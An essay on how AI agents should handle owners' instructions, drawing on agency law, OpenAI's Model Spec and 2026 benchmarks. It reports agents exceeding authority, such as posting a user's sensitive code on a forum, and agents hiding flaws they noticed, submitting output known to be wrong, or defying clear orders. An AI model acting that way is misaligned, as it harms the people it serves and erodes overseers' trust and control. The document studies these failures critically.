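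Liu and colleagues tackle the related problem of agents that ignore the task. In ordinary training, a model can learn to predict the next action from its surroundings and increasingly ignore the instruction. Their method penalises the model when it can too easily predict a recorded action after being given a different instruction. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.

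These methods could discourage an agent from warning the owner that her instruction is doing harm. "Keep the discount" is a clear request, so a reward like CIGAsk's would penalise the agent for raising it with her again. A strict limit on questions might have the same effect, because her order seems to leave nothing to ask. Developers who train agents to ask less should score warnings about harmful instructions separately from questions.

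### Evidence against a clear instruction

All of these benchmarks mainly test how agents handle missing information, and Pu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out conflicting information. Far fewer tests examine what an agent does when it has evidence against a person's proposal.

The closest study is *XYEval*, from Google DeepMind (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It added a confident but wrong suggestion to the tasks in six benchmarks, such as a customer's belief that upgrading to business class would solve a booking problem. The tasks were otherwise unchanged, so any fall in the score came from the suggestion. The study tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest fall, from 67% to 36% on command-line tasks. In customer service, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 89% to 79% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 86% to 54%.

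In their private reasoning, the agents in the customer-service tests recognised the flaw in 92% of cases on average. In 23% to 34% of those cases, depending on the Gemini model, the agent never told the customer. The simulated customer would have listened, because Wu and colleagues had instructed it to accept the agent's guidance if the agent objected.

Insistent customers made results slightly worse in most tests. When one demanded "Are you calling me a liar?", the agent gave up and transferred the call. Telling agents to expect insistence and defend their reasoning helped considerably. With an insistent customer, the instruction cut the share of cases in which Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed silent from 26% to 9%, and its performance loss on airline tasks from 53% to 16%.

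The shop owner with a false belief about profit is in much the same position as these customers, but the owner with the regulars is not, because the customer's suggestion in XYEval is always wrong. An agent that argued with every customer might therefore score very well on XYEval, but the owner with the regulars would find it unbearable.

Coding agents have shown related failures. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) lists a category in which an agent has explicit evidence that its output is wrong and submits it anyway. In a case from *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a user tells an agent to let anyone with a link download files that previously required a login. The agent recognises that this would expose customers' sensitive data and considers pausing. The benchmark finds that standing instructions to persist until a task is done can override an agent's decision to stop. The harm in this case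 falls on other people rather than the person giving the order, but the shop's developer should still be careful with phrases like "never give up".

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey clear instructions that lead to a worse payoff. In one test, a model could take one marshmallow now or wait and get two, and the user ordered it to take the one. In the other, it could take 15 marshmallows now or wait and get three, and the user ordered it to wait. Each of 12 models took each test 20 times. Seven mostly obeyed both orders, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 mini mostly defied both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to take the one marshmallow in the first test but always waited in the second. The twelfth model misunderstood the rules.

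Bühler and colleagues think the pattern of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is best, because such a model is hard to exploit and still stops when told. They also warn that a model may lack information the user has, in which case resisting her amounts to overruling her. But the marshmallows went to the model, so the test shows whether a model will give up its own reward on request, which is a different question from whether it will let a person lose hers. The shop's agent should first tell the user what the order would cost and let her answer, but the models in the test could only take or wait.

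A better test would give an agent two owners with the same sales records and the same instruction to keep a discount. One owner would be wrong about the discount's effect on profit, and the other would be keeping it for her regulars. The agent would score well if it sent both owners the figures, ended the first owner's discount when she changed her mind, and left the second owner's prices unchanged.

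## What do agency law and developers' rules require?

Courts have long had to decide what a human manager owes a shop owner whose orders lose money. In the United States, the standard summary of those decisions is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of agency as the starting point for a test of AI agents. Under that definition, agency arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on her behalf "and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees too.

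### What a manager owes an owner

A human manager has authority to do what he reasonably believes the owner wants him to do. If he knows that she uses a word in an unusual way, he must go by her meaning. Otherwise he must read her orders as a reasonable person in his position would, given what he knows of her situation and objectives. Suppose she orders a 90% discount but has never gone above 20%, and she is now on a long flight. He can't reasonably believe that she wants 90%, so he may leave the price alone until she lands, and the law treats him as following the order she meant to give.

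An agent must obey a clear order if it is lawful. The Restatement's rule contains no exception for unwise instructions. The principal's goal of making a profit helps the agent to interpret an ambiguous order, but it doesn't entitle the agent to disregard a clear one.

He must also stay within his authority. If she has told him to keep the discount and he ends it, he has breached this duty even if profit rises by $500 a week. She can sue him for any loss he causes. If she likes the result, she can ratify what he did, which makes it count as authorised after all.

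But a manager who keeps the discount running and never mentions the $500 has also failed her. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that he has reason to know his principal would want, unless she has told him otherwise or he owes someone else a stronger duty to keep them private. The manager must therefore try to tell her the sales figures. He must do the same with a forecast that the regulars will leave at full price, even if it makes her less likely to follow his advice. If she has heard enough about the discount, she can tell him to stop reporting on it.

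Either the owner or the manager can end the arrangement. The owner can revoke the manager's authority at almost any time, even if she promised not to. Similarly, a human broker holding a client to a seven-day delay on panic sales couldn't stop her from dismissing him on the second day. The manager can resign rather than run the discount, though he may owe the owner damages if resigning breaks his contract.

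### Objectives and means

A lawyer is an agent who usually knows much more than the principal, the client, about how to get what the client wants. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which most states have adopted in some form, the client sets the objectives. The lawyer must consult the client about the means but chooses many of them, such as which arguments to make and which evidence to object to. The lawyer must also give candid advice, even when the client won't like it, and may discuss money or morality as well as law.

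The discount is probably the owner's decision, even if it is a means to profit, which this division would otherwise leave to the expert. The association's official commentary adds that lawyers usually defer to clients on how much to spend and on concern for other people whom a decision might hurt. Both apply here, because the discount costs the owner $500 a week and she may be keeping it for the sake of her regulars.

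A lawyer who fundamentally disagrees with a client's choice may withdraw from the case, but must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice and handing over papers. An agent that declines to run the discount could follow the same rule by telling the owner in good time and making sure she can set the prices herself.

The US Supreme Court considered a much graver conflict over objectives in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Robert McCoy was accused of murdering his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. He insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police had killed them. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and that the only way to save McCoy's life was to admit the killings and ask the jury for mercy. McCoy was furious and tried to fire him shortly before the trial, but the judge refused. English told the jury that McCoy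 had killed all three, although McCoy testified that he hadn't. The jury convicted McCoy and sentenced him to death.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that decisions like McCoy's aren't tactical, because "they are choices about what the client's objectives in fact are". English had assumed that McCoy wanted above all to stay alive. Ginsburg noted that a defendant might care more about not admitting to killing members of his family, or might prefer a small chance of acquittal to a lifetime in prison. English could have been right about the jury and still have pursued the wrong goal. An agent makes the same mistake when it counts the shop's profit but leaves out the regular customers.

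The ruling also protects a client who is simply mistaken. McCoy didn't have to show that his plan was sensible or that English's admission had changed the verdict. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that English had admitted only the killings and had argued that McCoy lacked the intent needed for first-degree murder. He also thought English had faced a nearly impossible choice, since McCoy's story was so hard to believe. The death sentences don't settle the dispute, because English would have had no more right to decide if his strategy had saved McCoy's life.

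An earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), limits the ruling. A lawyer repeatedly explained a similar plan to his client, Nixon, who neither agreed nor objected, and the Supreme Court held that the lawyer could go ahead. The shop's agent shouldn't treat the owner's silence as permission to end the discount, though. Nixon had given his lawyer no contrary instruction, but the owner has given the agent one, and it still applies when she ignores a message.

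McCoy had a constitutional right to direct his own defence, while the owner's claim to decide whether to run a discount rests on ordinary agency law. In both cases, the expert must advise the principal, and if the principal still disagrees, the principal's decision stands.

### When a client can't decide well

The Model Rules have a special provision for clients with diminished capacity, meaning a reduced ability to make adequately considered decisions. The lawyer must keep the relationship as normal as reasonably possible. The lawyer may take protective action only on a reasonable belief that all of these are true:

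- The client has diminished capacity.
- The client is at risk of substantial harm, physical, financial or otherwise, unless someone acts.
- The client can't adequately act in their own interest.

Even then, the rule starts with mild measures. The lawyer can consult relatives or use a reconsideration period, which is similar to the delay the owner set for her own panic sales. In more serious cases, the lawyer can ask for a guardian to be appointed, but the court decides that rather than the lawyer.

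English believed that McCoy had serious mental and emotional problems and told the jury so when he asked for mercy. But a court had found McCoy competent to stand trial, and a client may be able to make decisions even if his lawyer doesn't believe his story. An agent that inferred from the discount that the owner couldn't manage her money would be making the same mistake. If it had better evidence, such as her being unable to explain a sudden run of large payments to a stranger, it could reasonably hold a payment briefly and contact someone she had named in advance.

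### OpenAI's version of these duties

The *Model Spec* that OpenAI used until October 2026 gives its models much the same role. It compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision (OpenAI, 2025). A model may consider a user's long-term goals but may not pursue goals that the user's instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for instance, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

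For longer tasks, the model and the user need a shared "scope of autonomy". It covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the model proposes terms: flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, airport transfers, a $4,000 limit, and completion within 24 hours. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions and start approving everything by habit.

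The model must then keep to the scope. If it could do much better by going beyond that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. The 2025 text allows no exceptions, even for an action that seems to be in the user's best interest.

The October 2026 version states the general principle more strongly. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises both a model that only follows instructions literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, so the model can raise that possibility before sending it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of those values, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Sending the shop owner her figures does that, but ending her discount doesn't, however much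 it raises her profit.

Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, but some changes matter here. A model may not get round a restriction by delegating, so the shop's agent couldn't have a second agent end the discount. But OpenAI now lets users explicitly override its rule on limiting side effects, which nobody outside the company could override before. An owner who told her agent not to worry about side effects would now give up some protection, perhaps without realising it.

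### Why forbid even helpful overstepping?

The immediate purpose of OpenAI's strict scope rule is to prevent harmful misunderstandings and surprises. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives broader reasons for using explicit rules. A model rarely has full information about a user's situation or the safeguards outside the conversation, so a rule can replace a judgement that the model is badly placed to make. Rules also make behaviour more predictable and let outsiders check it. And OpenAI doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own views of what is good for society, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for all their users.

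An exception for the user's best interests would also be hard to contain, since the agent itself would have to decide when it applied. An agent that has never heard of the regulars would sincerely believe that ending the discount was in the owner's interest. The exception would give it permission in exactly the case where it was wrong. (Corrigibility has a similar rationale: a veto is worth most when the agent's model is mistaken.)

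The strict rule can lead to avoidable losses. Suppose the shop's freezer fails at two in the morning with $3,000 of stock inside. An engineer would charge $350 to come at once, but the agent may spend only $200 without asking, and the owner is asleep. Under the rule, the agent keeps messaging her while the stock thaws. A human manager could call the engineer, under a principle set out in the previous Restatement, from 1958. If something unforeseen happens and the agent can't reach the principal, the agent may do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss, unless they have agreed otherwise.

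Calling the engineer would save the owner $2,650. But the same freedom could lead the agent to end the discount she keeps for her regulars, and ending it would cost her $300 a week on balance. If she were away for nine weeks, that loss would cancel the gain from the freezer. The law can give human managers some discretion partly because a court can examine each case afterwards and make a careless manager pay. An AI agent has no money to pay with, and copies of it may be making the same mistake in thousands of other shops.

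The owner can avoid much of the strict rule's downside by authorizing the agent in advance to act in certain emergencies. For example, she might let it spend up to $500 to prevent a loss of stock if she hasn't answered within 20 minutes. This permission is narrow, and it rests on her agreement rather than the agent's theory of what she wants. It won't help in emergencies she didn't foresee, where the strict rule can still lead to losses.

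### Do models keep to the rules?

OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In March 2026 it published its own tests, meant to measure how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI reads the results as a real improvement over time, though it notes that the comparison slightly disadvantages older models by judging them against newer policies. The tests use a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible, so they can't examine any one rule very closely.

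GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3 Codex discusses how to prevent data destruction but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model stays within an agreed scope more broadly, for instance by pausing for clarification when it should.

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly in October 2026, with models from four companies. They collected 44 documented cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and built 286 tasks from them. In one, a user asks an agent to work out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The agent could finish each task without overstepping, and could message a simulated user at any time.

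The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. The overall rate was almost the same in runs where the agent completed its task, so an owner can't infer from a finished job that the agent stayed within its limits. It was also about the same whether the models used low reasoning effort (19.3%) or high (19.1%).

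More surprisingly, on matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often when doing so would directly harm safety or privacy (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), a difference that could be due to chance. They also overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings (17.6%), again on matched tasks. An agent trained to avoid harm and resist attackers may therefore still tidy up a shop's prices without asking.

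Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, because agents cautious enough to ask may also be cautious in other ways. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far. Real users often approve requests without paying close attention, so they would probably catch fewer of these proposals.

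Clear limits seem to help more. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks with and without a statement of what they were allowed to touch. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the matched tasks without the statement and in none with it. Removing the statement also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model they compared across agents. Qu and colleagues caution test designers that a benchmark that spells out the limits no longer measures whether agents can infer them. For the shop owner, the results suggest writing "don't change any price without asking me" instead of leaving the agent to work it out.

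Neither study isolates cases in which overstepping would clearly benefit the user. The strict scope rule addresses those cases, and they are probably where the rule is hardest for a helpful model to follow.

### Whose interests does the agent serve?

An agent can follow all the owner's instructions and still be disloyal to her. Suppose its developer charges 2% of the shop's takings. The discount raises takings by $1,000 a week, so the developer earns an extra $20 while the owner loses $500. The developer then has little reason to make the agent mention the loss. If it charged a share of profit instead, it would have a reason to make the agent push her to end the discount, however much she values her regular customers.

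Agency law requires a human agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. For instance, an agent who buys goods for the principal can't take a commission from the supplier unless he first tells the principal the important facts and she consents. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), warns that companies selling AI agents in the United States face no comparable requirement to disclose their conflicts of interest.

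The brief's main example is Amazon. In April 2025 Amazon introduced an agent that buys products from other websites without the shopper leaving its app, and in May 2026 it made the agent part of a broader shopping assistant that draws on a person's full purchase history. The service is convenient, but Amazon gains from keeping shoppers in its app, collecting data on what they buy from competitors, and possibly steering them towards its advertisers. According to the brief, shoppers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Amazon therefore has an incentive to steer shoppers, and they can't easily detect it, but this doesn't prove that Amazon has done so.

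OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec covers part of the problem. It forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In one of its examples, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. But businesses that build on OpenAI's models rank above users in the Spec's chain of command, and may tell a model to promote their own products. That is reasonable for an assistant on a store's website, since customers know it works for the store, but much less reasonable for an agent that a company presents as the shopper's own.

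Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, because it works only if people have the time and skill to assess what they read and an alternative if they dislike it. Users also can't see the options an agent passed over. They propose a legal duty of loyalty for both the company that trains a model and the company that offers the agent to users, especially in areas such as finance and health. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would move toward such a duty by forbidding agents to benefit at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

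Placing the duty on companies also avoids a difficulty with applying agency law to AI directly. Under the Restatement's commentary, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't itself be an agent. An AI system can't be sued or fined, and it isn't clear what it would mean for one to have a disloyal motive. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), argue that the law should therefore judge AI by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds agency law useful for identifying problems such as hidden information and unclear authority, but doubts that its usual remedies will work. Those remedies are incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment, and an AI agent may act too fast, and for reasons too obscure, for them to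 have much effect.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized a proposal to impose a similar duty of loyalty on social media companies in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They objected that directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. A statute could put users first, but a company that depends entirely on advertising might then have to change how it makes money to comply.

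Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to act in users' best interests within the task users have delegated. If a court measured those interests by profit, the developer could be liable for letting the shop owner keep her discount, and the safest design would be an agent that nagged her or refused. Lawyers avoid this problem because they owe loyalty to the objectives the client has chosen. Defining the developer's duty in a similar way would make it liable if its agent hid the $500 from her, but not if she read the figures and kept the discount anyway.
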